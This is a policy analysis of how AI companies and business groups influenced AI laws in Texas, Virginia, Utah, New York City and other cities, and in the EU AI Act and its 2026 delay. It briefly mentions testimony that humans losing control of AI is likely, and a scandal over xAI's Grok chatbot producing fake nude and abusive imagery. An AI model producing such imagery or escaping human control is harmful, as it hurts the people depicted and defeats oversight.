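In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) in December 2024 as a broad bill resembling Colorado's 2024 law. In March 2025, before any vote, he replaced it with a much shorter and narrower bill, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June.

Texas's TRAIGA mainly bans building or using AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. If a hiring tool rejects more women than men, that result alone doesn't prove a violation. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Companies get 60 days to fix a violation, and they can test products in a sandbox for up to 36 months.

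Business groups had objected to the first version, and nearly everything they disliked was removed. But free-market conservatives had objected too, and Republicans controlled both chambers, so Capriglione may have judged that his own party would never pass the original. Whatever the reason, a researcher who scored only the text that reached a vote would miss most of what changed.

Virginia's HB 2094 kept its broad form, placing a duty of care on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Democrats passed it by a slim margin in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican and former private equity executive, vetoed it in March, saying it would discourage investment and jobs. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* lists the veto among cases of governors serving as the industry's backstop.

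The industry got what it wanted in Virginia, but Youngkin would probably have vetoed HB 2094 without being lobbied. A Democrat, Abigail Spanberger, replaced him in January 2026, which offers a partial test. If his veto had been the only obstacle, a similar bill should have become law that year, but Brennen's mid-year survey listed none in Virginia. By then Colorado was abandoning the model that HB 2094 had followed, so Youngkin's departure wasn't enough to revive the bill.

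### Utah and the White House

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, sponsored HB 286 in Utah, a Republican state. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write that the bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, including a separate plan for protecting children. In February 2026 the White House sent Utah's Senate leadership a memo in which it opposed the bill and called it unfixable. The bill did not become law.

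The December order had favoured leaving child safety to the states, so the memo suggests that adding child protection to a frontier bill was not enough to prevent a federal objection. Utah's legislators had passed a chatbot law in 2025, so they were not against regulating AI in general. The federal objection is therefore a more plausible cause here than in Colorado, where leaders had promised changes long before Washington intervened. However, a short session and doubts among the senators could also have stopped the Utah bill.

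Whether the White House's objection counts as industry influence depends on the reason for it. Officials there wanted one light national standard. Several large AI companies and investors wanted the same thing, and the companies had lobbied the administration for it, but the officials may have favored it from the start. A company that persuades the White House can affect a bill in Utah without registering a lobbyist there, and its spending would appear only in the federal totals, if at all.

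## City and county rules on AI and data centres

The industry's worst defeats over AI have come from local voters, who sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November 2026. City rules on AI systems have been less effective. New York City's law on hiring software, the best known, has affected few employers, and Texas has barred its cities from making such rules.

### New York City's law on hiring software

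Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City to have an independent auditor check their automated hiring tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023.

The bill lost much of its content before the council voted. According to VICE's *Business Lobby Tries to Weaken Law Regulating Bias in Hiring Algorithms*, the original 2020 version would have required software developers to test their tools before selling them, and it covered every protected group, including older and disabled applicants. It then stalled for more than a year. A revised version, which put all the duties on employers and covered only race, ethnicity and sex, appeared on 9 November 2021. The council passed it the next day at the request of Mayor Bill de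 Blasio.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, suggests that developers were left out because a city has legal power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere. That can't be the whole explanation, because Berkeley, California, later forbade companies to sell rent-setting software to its landlords, wherever the companies were based. In Government Technology's *NYC Set to Regulate AI Tools in the Hiring Process*, Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union blamed lobbying by the vendors. Employers, who were left with the whole burden, don't seem to have been behind the change. Kathryn Wylde, who ran the Partnership for New York City, a lobby for large employers, told VICE that the council had acted "without employer input".

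In November 2022, Wylde emailed the law's supporters and asked them to back an amendment removing the audit, arguing that no agreed standards for one existed. The Partnership, whose members include IBM and Citi, also wanted to drop a rule requiring employers to notify candidates ten days in advance. Employers got neither change. They had much more success with the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that wrote the detailed rules.

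The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under the agency's rule, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20%, the law doesn't apply, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. It would apply if the score counted for 41% and the interview for 39%. The employer sets the weights, and applicants never see them. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Government Technology that a company would have to be "stupid" to arrange its hiring so that the law applied.

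The agency heard warnings about the definition before it adopted the final rule. It published a first draft in September 2022 and a second in December, and held a hearing on each, according to CIO Dive. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, predicted in its comments that very few employers would meet the definition. City & State's *NYC's law to prevent artificial intelligence bias in hiring is in limbo* (2023) reported that Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council member who had voted for the law, told the January hearing that the wording could reduce the law's reach. The final rule kept the test but slightly widened the technical description of the software covered, according to the National Law Review.

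Business groups had lobbied for a narrow definition, and *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) traced the agency's choice partly to that lobbying. The agency also had its own reasons, since it had to turn a vague phrase into something an employer could apply, and a narrow law is cheaper to enforce. But it could have chosen a broader test, as Colorado's attorney general did in his 2026 draft rules.

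### How few employers complied

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for evidence of compliance. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. An employer that posts nothing may be ignoring the law, but it may also use no such tool or have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, and an outsider can't tell which.

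For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Not all of that software ranks people, so fewer than 98% of the companies should have published an audit, but the gap is still very large.

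The published audits also reveal less than they seem to. Each one compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8. Federal agencies have traditionally treated anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so it allows a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as the employer publishes the number. Almost all the ratios in the student study were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could hide much worse results. For example, a tool might advance 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, along with 10 of 100 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 100 of those applicants were women, the true ratio would be 0.55.

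In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline about hiring tools never reached the right agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

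The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complained, to look for violators on its own initiative, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. Because the hotline lost most of the test calls, the small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

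Employers therefore lost on both of their stated demands, the audit and the notice, but still got most of what they wanted. A study that only compared the Partnership's requests with the final law would find that it got neither. The weak enforcement is harder to attribute to employers, because nobody has shown that they lobbied to keep the agency's budget small or its hotline confusing.

The law did have some effect. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers stopped using the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Enforcement may also be improving. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, gave the agency more money and staff and put it under Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to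 clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists automated hiring tools among the things companies should now check. Levine could propose a broader definition without asking the council, because the narrow one is in the agency's rule and not in the statute. State legislators have also proposed bills that would close the gap and let applicants sue both employers and developers, according to Fisher Phillips, another law firm.

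### Bans on facial recognition

San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition passed 8–1 and applied only to the city's own departments. The police had stopped testing the technology two years earlier, so the ban took away little that they were using, and losing the city as a customer would not have hurt any vendor. Most of the local opposition came from police and from residents worried about crime. A few months later the city had to amend the ordinance because it had accidentally banned employees' phones that unlock by scanning a face.

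Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020. It banned facial recognition in its own departments and in private businesses open to the public, such as shops and hotels, and it let people sue for up to $1,000 a day, or their actual losses if higher. Amazon spent about $24,000 lobbying the city, and banks and other local businesses asked for exceptions, but the council passed both ordinances unanimously. The timing helped. After the police killing of George Floyd that May, IBM had left the facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to police. Having just done so for ethical reasons, these companies were in a poor position to argue that the city was overreacting.

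Some other bans on facial recognition didn't last. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia's legislature in effect barred local police from using the technology in 2021, then reversed itself a year later. Baltimore restricted private use in 2021 over the objections of the security industry's trade association, but the ordinance had an expiry date, and the council let it lapse at the end of 2022.

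Crime explains the New Orleans and Virginia reversals better than vendors' lobbying does. Murders had risen sharply across the country, and police chiefs wanted facial recognition back. But police departments are deployers of the technology, and a vendor has little need to lobby when a police chief is satisfied with its product. In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, a measure sponsored by the mayor that loosened oversight of police technology but left the facial recognition ban in place. Its main donors included Chris Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire who later paid for much of Grow California's campaign.

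A city ban also does not bind police in other cities. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches for them.

### Bans on rent-setting software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that the software used private data from competing landlords, so that those who followed its advice could raise rents together without speaking to each other. Newsday, citing the lawsuit, quotes a RealPage executive as saying there is "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing.

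Six cities passed bans on landlords' use of pricing algorithms that took effect between 2024 and 2026. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists San Francisco, Berkeley, Philadelphia, Minneapolis, San Diego and Seattle. JD Supra's *RealPage Opens New Front in Algorithmic Pricing Challenges* reports that Berkeley's ordinance bars landlords from using a "coordinated pricing algorithm" and anyone from selling them one. Violators face fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Philadelphia lets private plaintiffs sue for three times their losses plus lawyers' fees, whereas Colorado's law on automated decisions leaves enforcement to one official.

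RealPage opposed the bans, but its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the company "had no opportunity whatsoever to participate" before Berkeley's council voted on its ban in March 2025, according to PYMNTS. The industry may be weak in city councils partly because a council can act before a company in another state notices. Renters, by contrast, are numerous in all six cities and already had organisations that fought landlords over other issues.

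RealPage sued Berkeley on 2 April 2025, arguing that its recommendations were speech protected by the First Amendment. Within a week, Berkeley was considering repealing its ban on rent-setting software, and the judge delayed her ruling while it did so (Daily Journal, *Judge lets Berkeley reconsider ban on rent-setting software before ruling*, 2025). A city of about 120,000 people has good reason to fear the legal costs, even with a strong case. But the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, declined to stop the ban from taking effect on 24 April (Bloomberg Law, *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley’s AI Rent Pricing Ban*, 2025). Miller (2025) reported in *RealPage fails to convince US judge to halt Berkeley’s AI rent pricing ban* that free-speech protection would not cover the software if landlords used it to fix prices.

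In July the city amended the ordinance but kept the ban. It explained that court cases "may take years to resolve" and that tenants needed relief sooner (City of Berkeley, 2025).

Nagaram, in *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech*, argued that the suit appeared to have discouraged other cities and states from passing bans. It may have discouraged some, but New York State passed a ban later in 2025, and RealPage sued over that too. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had vetoed a state-wide ban that May. RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department restricts its software's use of competitors' recent private data but doesn't forbid the product. The states that had joined the federal suit did not sign the settlement, and city and state bans may be stricter, as Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* points out. RealPage therefore got better terms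 from the federal government than from the cities.

### Data centres on the ballot

The 41 measures of 3 November were in ten states. Bonatesta (2026) sorted them by type in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, and the table groups her categories.

| Type of measure | Number | Binding? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Yes | All passed |
| Partial bans, such as on large sites only | 12 | Yes | All passed |
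| Six-month pauses | 3 | Yes | All passed |
| Rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Yes | All passed |
| Statements of opposition | 2 | No | Both passed |
| Rezoning and other steps that would help a project | 6 | Yes | All failed |
| Statements of support | 7 | No | All failed |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Yes | Failed |

Opponents therefore won 31 of the 32 binding measures. The 41 measures involved fewer than 41 separate fights, since four of the defeated ones were rezonings in one Ohio town, Wilmington. All seven Illinois measures were advisory, so councils there can ignore them. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

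The places that voted were also not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot after a project has already caused a dispute, and many other counties approved data centres in 2026 without a vote. But opposition extended well beyond the towns with measures. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary statewide ban on new data centres. Voters also sided against data centres in all six local measures decided earlier in 2026. Three more votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

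Applied Digital had started building a $3 billion data centre in Harwood in 2025, before the measure came to a vote. That may help explain the exception, since voters were deciding about future reviews when one large project and its tax payments were already on the way.

Companies have had far more success with local officials. They often ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements before revealing who wants to build. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centres had signed one. In The Dalles, Oregon, the city went to court in 2021 to keep a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres used, and Google paid the city's legal costs. The city gave up the case a year later, and the records showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water.

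Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, because land prices jump when sellers learn that Google is buying. But secrecy also means that residents often learn of a project only after officials have negotiated its terms. Many of those terms involve tax. Google received property-tax breaks in The Dalles, and Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost the state $928 million in the 2023 financial year.

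An official who signs such a deal may still be serving the public. Loudoun County, Virginia, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year from taxes on data-centre equipment, which pays for schools and keeps household taxes down. Carpenter and Moss's test of capture is hard to apply because people outside the negotiations cannot tell whether officials got good terms. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, did get to judge, and they rejected the list of terms guiding the village's negotiations with the developer EdgeConneX. Ortiz and Johnson report that in California, the city of Pittsburg backtracked on approvals after residents objected, and that voters in Monterey Park permanently banned data centres.

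### Whether this carries over to AI systems

The industry often loses its usual advantage from inaction when it wants to build data centres, because a company that needs rezoning or a permit can't legally build without it. The company is then the side seeking change, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that money helped that side less. Its position is stronger where the land is already zoned for industry or has no zoning. In Adams County, Ohio, two of the November measures created zoning for areas that had none, so a project there would need suitably zoned land.

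AI developers need no such permission from the cities where people use their models. In October 2026, New York's council held its first city-wide hearing on AI with major technology companies present. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, testified that losing control of AI was more likely than not on the current path, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The council can do almost nothing about how those companies train their models. Levine instead described a strategy of enforcing existing consumer and worker law against technology companies.

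The drawbacks of a data centre are also easy to notice. Neighbours hear the fans and see the construction, and they worry about their electricity bills and water. A biased hiring tool, by contrast, may reject thousands of people without any of them learning why. Rent-setting software falls in between, since tenants know what rent they are charged but can't see the algorithm behind it.

On 12 November 2026, New York's city council voted overwhelmingly to ban companies from charging people different prices based on their personal data. New York was the second US city to do so, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) cites an investigation in which a television cost $499 on the Target app inside the shop and $599 in the car park. The city could fine a company up to $1,000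 per transaction. Uber and other companies argued against the bill, but the council speaker, Julie Menin, who sponsored it, publicly rejected their arguments, according to *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026).

The pricing law is a clear defeat for large companies in the same city that produced Local Law 144, the hiring law. The design of the two laws may explain much of the difference. The hiring law lets companies keep using the tools if they hire an auditor, and it left an agency to define which tools it covers. The pricing law bans a practice, which leaves fewer terms for lobbyists to adjust later. The city will have to prove that a price came from personal data, though, and many of the accused companies deny using the practice. WilmerHale reminded its clients that comments and "Council engagement" work best before the text is final, and that was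 the case with the hiring law.

Citizens can use the ballot against an AI system, as voters in Portland, Maine, did in November 2020 when they strengthened a facial recognition ban that their council had passed a few months earlier. That measure, like San Francisco's ordinance, mainly restrained the city's own government. A similar campaign over hiring software would have to explain impact ratios to people who may never have encountered the tool, and companies could heavily outspend it. The data-centre results therefore probably apply to AI uses that residents notice and can ask a city simply to ban. They provide little evidence about whether voters could write a good audit rule, and none about frontier models.

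### How states take local powers away

A company that loses in a city can ask the state to override the rule, as tobacco firms did with local smoking rules. Ride-hailing companies did this successfully in the 2010s. In December 2015, Austin, Texas, required Uber and Lyft drivers to pass fingerprint checks. The companies forced a public vote and spent more than $8 million on the campaign, many times what their opponents had. In May 2016, 56% of voters sided against them, and both companies stopped operating in the city two days later. In May 2017, Governor Greg Abbott signed a state law that replaced all local ride-hailing rules in Texas, and the companies came back.

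By 2018, about 40 states had overridden at least some local rules on ride-hailing. The companies lobbied heavily, but that isn't the only explanation. A taxi trip often crosses several city boundaries, so a single state rule has advantages, and Texas governor Greg Abbott was already campaigning against local regulation in general. The service was also popular. In 2015, Uber used its app to rally riders against Mayor Bill de Blasio's plan to cap the number of ride-hailing cars in New York City, and he dropped it. The council passed a cap in 2018, once public concern about traffic and drivers' pay had grown.

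Several newer state laws limit what cities can do about AI, and their scope varies enormously.

| State law | Local rules it overrides | What local governments keep |
|---|---|---|
| Texas ride-hailing law (2017) | Almost all local regulation of ride-hailing companies | Some control at airports |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Rules adopted since 1 January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk | Other AI rules and land use |
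| Texas's TRAIGA (2025) | Any local rule on the use of AI systems | Probably land use |
| West Virginia's HB 2014 (2025) | Zoning, noise and other land-use rules for data centres that the state certifies | 30% of the property tax from the project for the host county |

SB 53's preemption clause took little power away from California's cities. Few cities would try to supervise catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't affect measures such as Berkeley's ban on rent-setting software or Monterey Park's ban on data centres. The clause did benefit frontier developers by removing the small chance that San Francisco, where several of them are based, would write its own safety law.

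TRAIGA takes much more power away from cities. If Houston copied New York's hiring law, TRAIGA would override it, and Texas itself requires no audit of hiring tools. Depending on how courts read the clause, it could also affect a Texas city's limits on its own police force's use of AI. Legislators kept this override but removed most of the duties that the first version placed on companies. Companies that deploy AI in Texas therefore face light state rules and no local ones, which is close to ideal for them. The override probably doesn't protect data centres from local zoning, because zoning a building is not regulating the use of an AI system.

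West Virginia's law exempts certified data centres from local zoning and noise rules, and the state uses half of the property tax they pay to reduce income tax. Legislators from other districts have a reason to vote for this even without lobbying, because their constituents share the tax benefit but don't live near the noise.

Existing law in some states already limits local power. Texas counties have no general power to zone land outside cities, where many data centres are built. In Pennsylvania, courts require each municipality to allow every lawful kind of land use somewhere, so a township that bans data centres completely risks losing in court. These limits predate the AI industry, which benefits from them without having lobbied for them.

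Ride-hailing is an imperfect guide to what states will do next. Uber could tell legislators that their constituents wanted the service and that car trips cross city lines. A data centre stays in one place, and most people say they don't want one nearby. An Ohio legislator who voted to cancel the November bans would be opposing many of the towns that passed them, in a state where seven in ten people want a pause. The argument for uniform rules is much stronger for software, which a company sells in the same form to every city. Cities' rules on AI systems are therefore more likely to be overridden by states than their decisions about land, even though companies' larger local defeats have been over land.

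## The European Union: a binding law, then a delay

The European Union is evidence against the idea that large, distant governments are always the easiest for industry to capture. It governs about 450 million people, more than the United States does, yet the AI Act it adopted in 2024 is broader than any AI law that Congress or a US state has in force. Companies may still have had a lot of influence, since the Act might have been stricter without them. In 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's main duties before they took effect.

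### Who decides and where companies came in

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft banned a few practices, put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending, and left most other AI alone. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. The Parliament and the Council each amended the draft, and negotiators from all three institutions then agreed on one text in private meetings called trilogues.

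Companies lobbied all three institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Members of the Parliament reported 277 meetings, two-thirds of them with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but it took these numbers from official registers, so they are good evidence of access.

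The written record is also better than California's for SB 53, because Sweden's government released papers that companies had sent to member states during the trilogues. One, a 134-page paper from Meta, set out the three institutions' versions of the Act in columns and added a fourth with Meta's preferred wording.

### General-purpose models

OpenAI's staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, five months before the company released ChatGPT. That September it sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that its models were not high-risk in themselves, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The paper objected to an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. The version of the law the Parliament adopted in June 2023 omitted the amendment.

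OpenAI also argued that the Act should not treat a tool as high-risk for merely helping a person, for example by drafting a job description. The final Act similarly exempts a system used in a sensitive field from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence decisions, and the provider makes that judgement itself.

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. The timing supports her view, but Google and Microsoft had made much the same argument, and some conservative members of the Parliament thought the stricter proposals covered harmless activities. It is therefore hard to tell how much OpenAI influenced the result.

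The Parliament's June 2023 text still put duties on developers of "foundation models", its term for the most versatile models. Negotiators for the Parliament and for Spain, which then chaired the Council, later proposed stricter testing and audits for the most powerful ones. On 10 November, Germany, France and Italy rejected the proposal, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). Most Council decisions need the support of governments representing 65% of the EU's population. The three countries had about 47%, so with one more government they could have blocked the whole Act.

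France and Germany each had an AI developer to protect. Mistral, a French start-up, had only 22 employees, but its lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, he had called for more regulation. The founder of Germany's Aleph Alpha and his colleagues had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Aleph Alpha wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI but not the models themselves, and the German government adopted the same position.

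This fits McConnell's argument that an organised group does best in a small constituency. Mistral was one lobby among hundreds in Brussels, but in Paris it was the country's best hope of a rival to ChatGPT, and the French government could take its case to the Council. But both governments already wanted a domestic AI industry, so they might have resisted the rules without any lobbying.

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The table compares the companies' requests with the Act.

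| Request | Made by | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Granted |
| Regulate only uses of AI, not the models | Microsoft, Aleph Alpha | Refused; every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties, and the largest models have more |
| Drop the role of independent experts in checking models | Microsoft | Granted |
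| Exempt models that a company has not released | Microsoft | Mostly granted |
| Limit disclosure rules to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | Refused; chatbots must also disclose that they are machines |
| Drop disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused; developers must publish a summary of their training data |
| Report energy efficiency, not environmental impact | Microsoft | Mostly granted; developers must record energy use |

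Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the companies had "successfully captured" the process. One negotiation isn't enough to show capture under the stricter test that Carpenter and Moss propose, and the companies also lost several points that mattered to them. The result was better for them than the Parliament's text of June 2023 but worse than the Commission's original draft, which had no chapter on their models. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, called it "perfectly manageable". In early 2024 only GPT-4 was large enough to fall under the heavier duties, but models have grown since, so the fixed threshold covers more of them each year.

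Two months after the deal, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Nobody has shown that it was, though the larger companies had lobbied less in the final weeks, when Mistral was making a case similar to theirs.

### The code of practice

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners could comment.

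Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* objected that the largest developers had more access than anyone else, including separate workshops with the experts. There was a practical reason for the workshops, since only a handful of companies know from experience what testing a frontier model involves. That experience also gave those companies an advantage over the other participants. In a confidential paper in early 2025, Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach". The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter criticising the code, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

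The third draft, in March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that developers had to assess to an optional list. The final code, published in July, named four risks that developers must always assess: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Developers had publicly emphasised most of these dangers themselves, so the change favoured them. But the code also asks developers of the most powerful models to bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. Legislators had left such experts out of the Act, perhaps because Microsoft persuaded them to, and California's legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 that summer.

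Most of the large developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all. The refusal suggests that Meta's lobbying had not achieved enough, but Meta gave up little by refusing. It still has to obey the Act, and signing the code, unlike following the official standards, creates no formal presumption of compliance. In 2026 the EU removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a binding legal act, so the code is now more likely to stay voluntary.

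### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen several digital laws. One of its two bills would amend the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compared the proposals with the industry's written demands and found close matches on the AI Act's start dates, registration and the use of sensitive data, though such matches don't show that the demands caused the proposals.

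The comparison also covers only the Commission's proposal, which the Parliament and the Council then changed. They reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*), and the Council followed on 29 June. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

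| Subject | What industry asked for | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and biometrics (originally from 2 August 2026) | A start at least 12 months after the standards are ready | A start once standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products (originally from 2 August 2027) | The same | The same, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
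| Registering systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Abolish | Abolish | Kept, with less information |
| Using sensitive personal data to detect bias | Allow for all AI systems | Allow | Allowed where strictly necessary |
| Machinery | Exempt from the Act | No exemption | Mostly exempt, but the Commission must add similar AI requirements to the machinery law |
| General-purpose models | Meta wanted to pause the whole Act | No pause | No pause |

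The registration rule is the clearest defeat for the industry. Providers had already won the right to decide for themselves whether the high-risk exemption applied to them. Without the register, regulators might not have known that a company had claimed the exemption. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, called the Commission's plan to drop the registration requirement "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act". The Parliament and the Council restored it.

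They also went beyond the Commission in the other direction by adding an exemption for machinery. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the Commission's bill amended two existing regulations and that the final law also amended a third, the Machinery Regulation.

German manufacturers are the most likely source of the push for looser rules on industrial AI. Siemens had asked for them, as had the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips. On 19 April, Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised at an industrial fair to free industrial AI from a regulatory "straightjacket", according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026). Four days later the Parliament favoured looser rules but the other member states still refused them, as Table.Media's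 *Industrial AI* (2026) reported. Within two weeks the member states gave way in the Council. A company that fails with one institution can still succeed through another, since member states weakened the Parliament's position in 2023 and the Parliament helped to weaken theirs in 2026.

The German industry federation BDI said in *AI Act Omnibus* (2026) that several changes "directly reflect input from industrial stakeholders". A lobby has a reason to tell its members this, but the documents and dates support its claim. The exemption is narrower than it sounds, because by August 2028 the Commission must write safety requirements for AI in machinery that give a level of protection consistent with the Act.

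The delay may last longer than the table suggests. If a company sells one copy of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling that model afterwards without complying, until it significantly changes the design. A firm that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, though frequent updates would make that harder.

Makers of medical devices wanted the same treatment as machinery and didn't get it. The trade group CCIA, which had asked for the delay, called it the "bare minimum", according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. BEUC, a European consumer group, said the deal rolled back key protections. The law also added the ban on fake nude images and child sexual abuse material after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since August.

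### Why the EU delayed

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay four months later. In between, the standards bodies missed their second deadline.

Late standards are a strong explanation for the delay because the problem was real and lasted. According to the European Parliament briefing, the standards bodies had published only one of the required standards by October 2026. Many national authorities weren't ready either. If the rules had started in August 2026, companies would have had to guess what some of them required, and in some countries nobody could have checked compliance. The company engineers on the standards committees might benefit from working slowly, but there is no evidence that they worked slowly.

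The final dates also fit this explanation better than they fit the lobbyists' demand. CCIA wanted the rules to start at least 12 months after the standards were ready, which would mean June 2028 or later if the standards bodies finish in June 2027. The law sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, regardless of when the standards are ready.

Worries about competitiveness help explain why the Commission offered more than a delay. In November 2024 EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution", after Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, reported on the EU's weak growth. The Commission has since proposed ten simplification packages, covering subjects from farming to chemicals, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AI companies can't have caused all of that, though it helped their arguments about growth. Critics doubt the changes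 will help European firms. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* warned that looser rules could entrench the foreign companies that dominate these markets.

The campaign group Liberties blames lobbying by large technology companies and by the US, Danish and German governments for the delay. American pressure was heavy, but Washington probably didn't dictate the outcome. The leading US developers and their government had objected most to the rules for general-purpose models, which the EU didn't postpone. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

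Even without lobbying, the EU would probably have postponed the high-risk rules, perhaps for less time. The machinery exemption is a better example of industry influence, and European manufacturers gained more from it than American AI developers did.

### A slower version of Colorado

Like Colorado, the EU passed a broad law with a long wait before it took effect, and companies used the wait to ask for changes. In both places the approaching start date put pressure on legislators, because the original rules would have taken effect if legislators had failed to agree. The EU delayed its rules for uses such as hiring by sixteen months, compared with eleven in Colorado.

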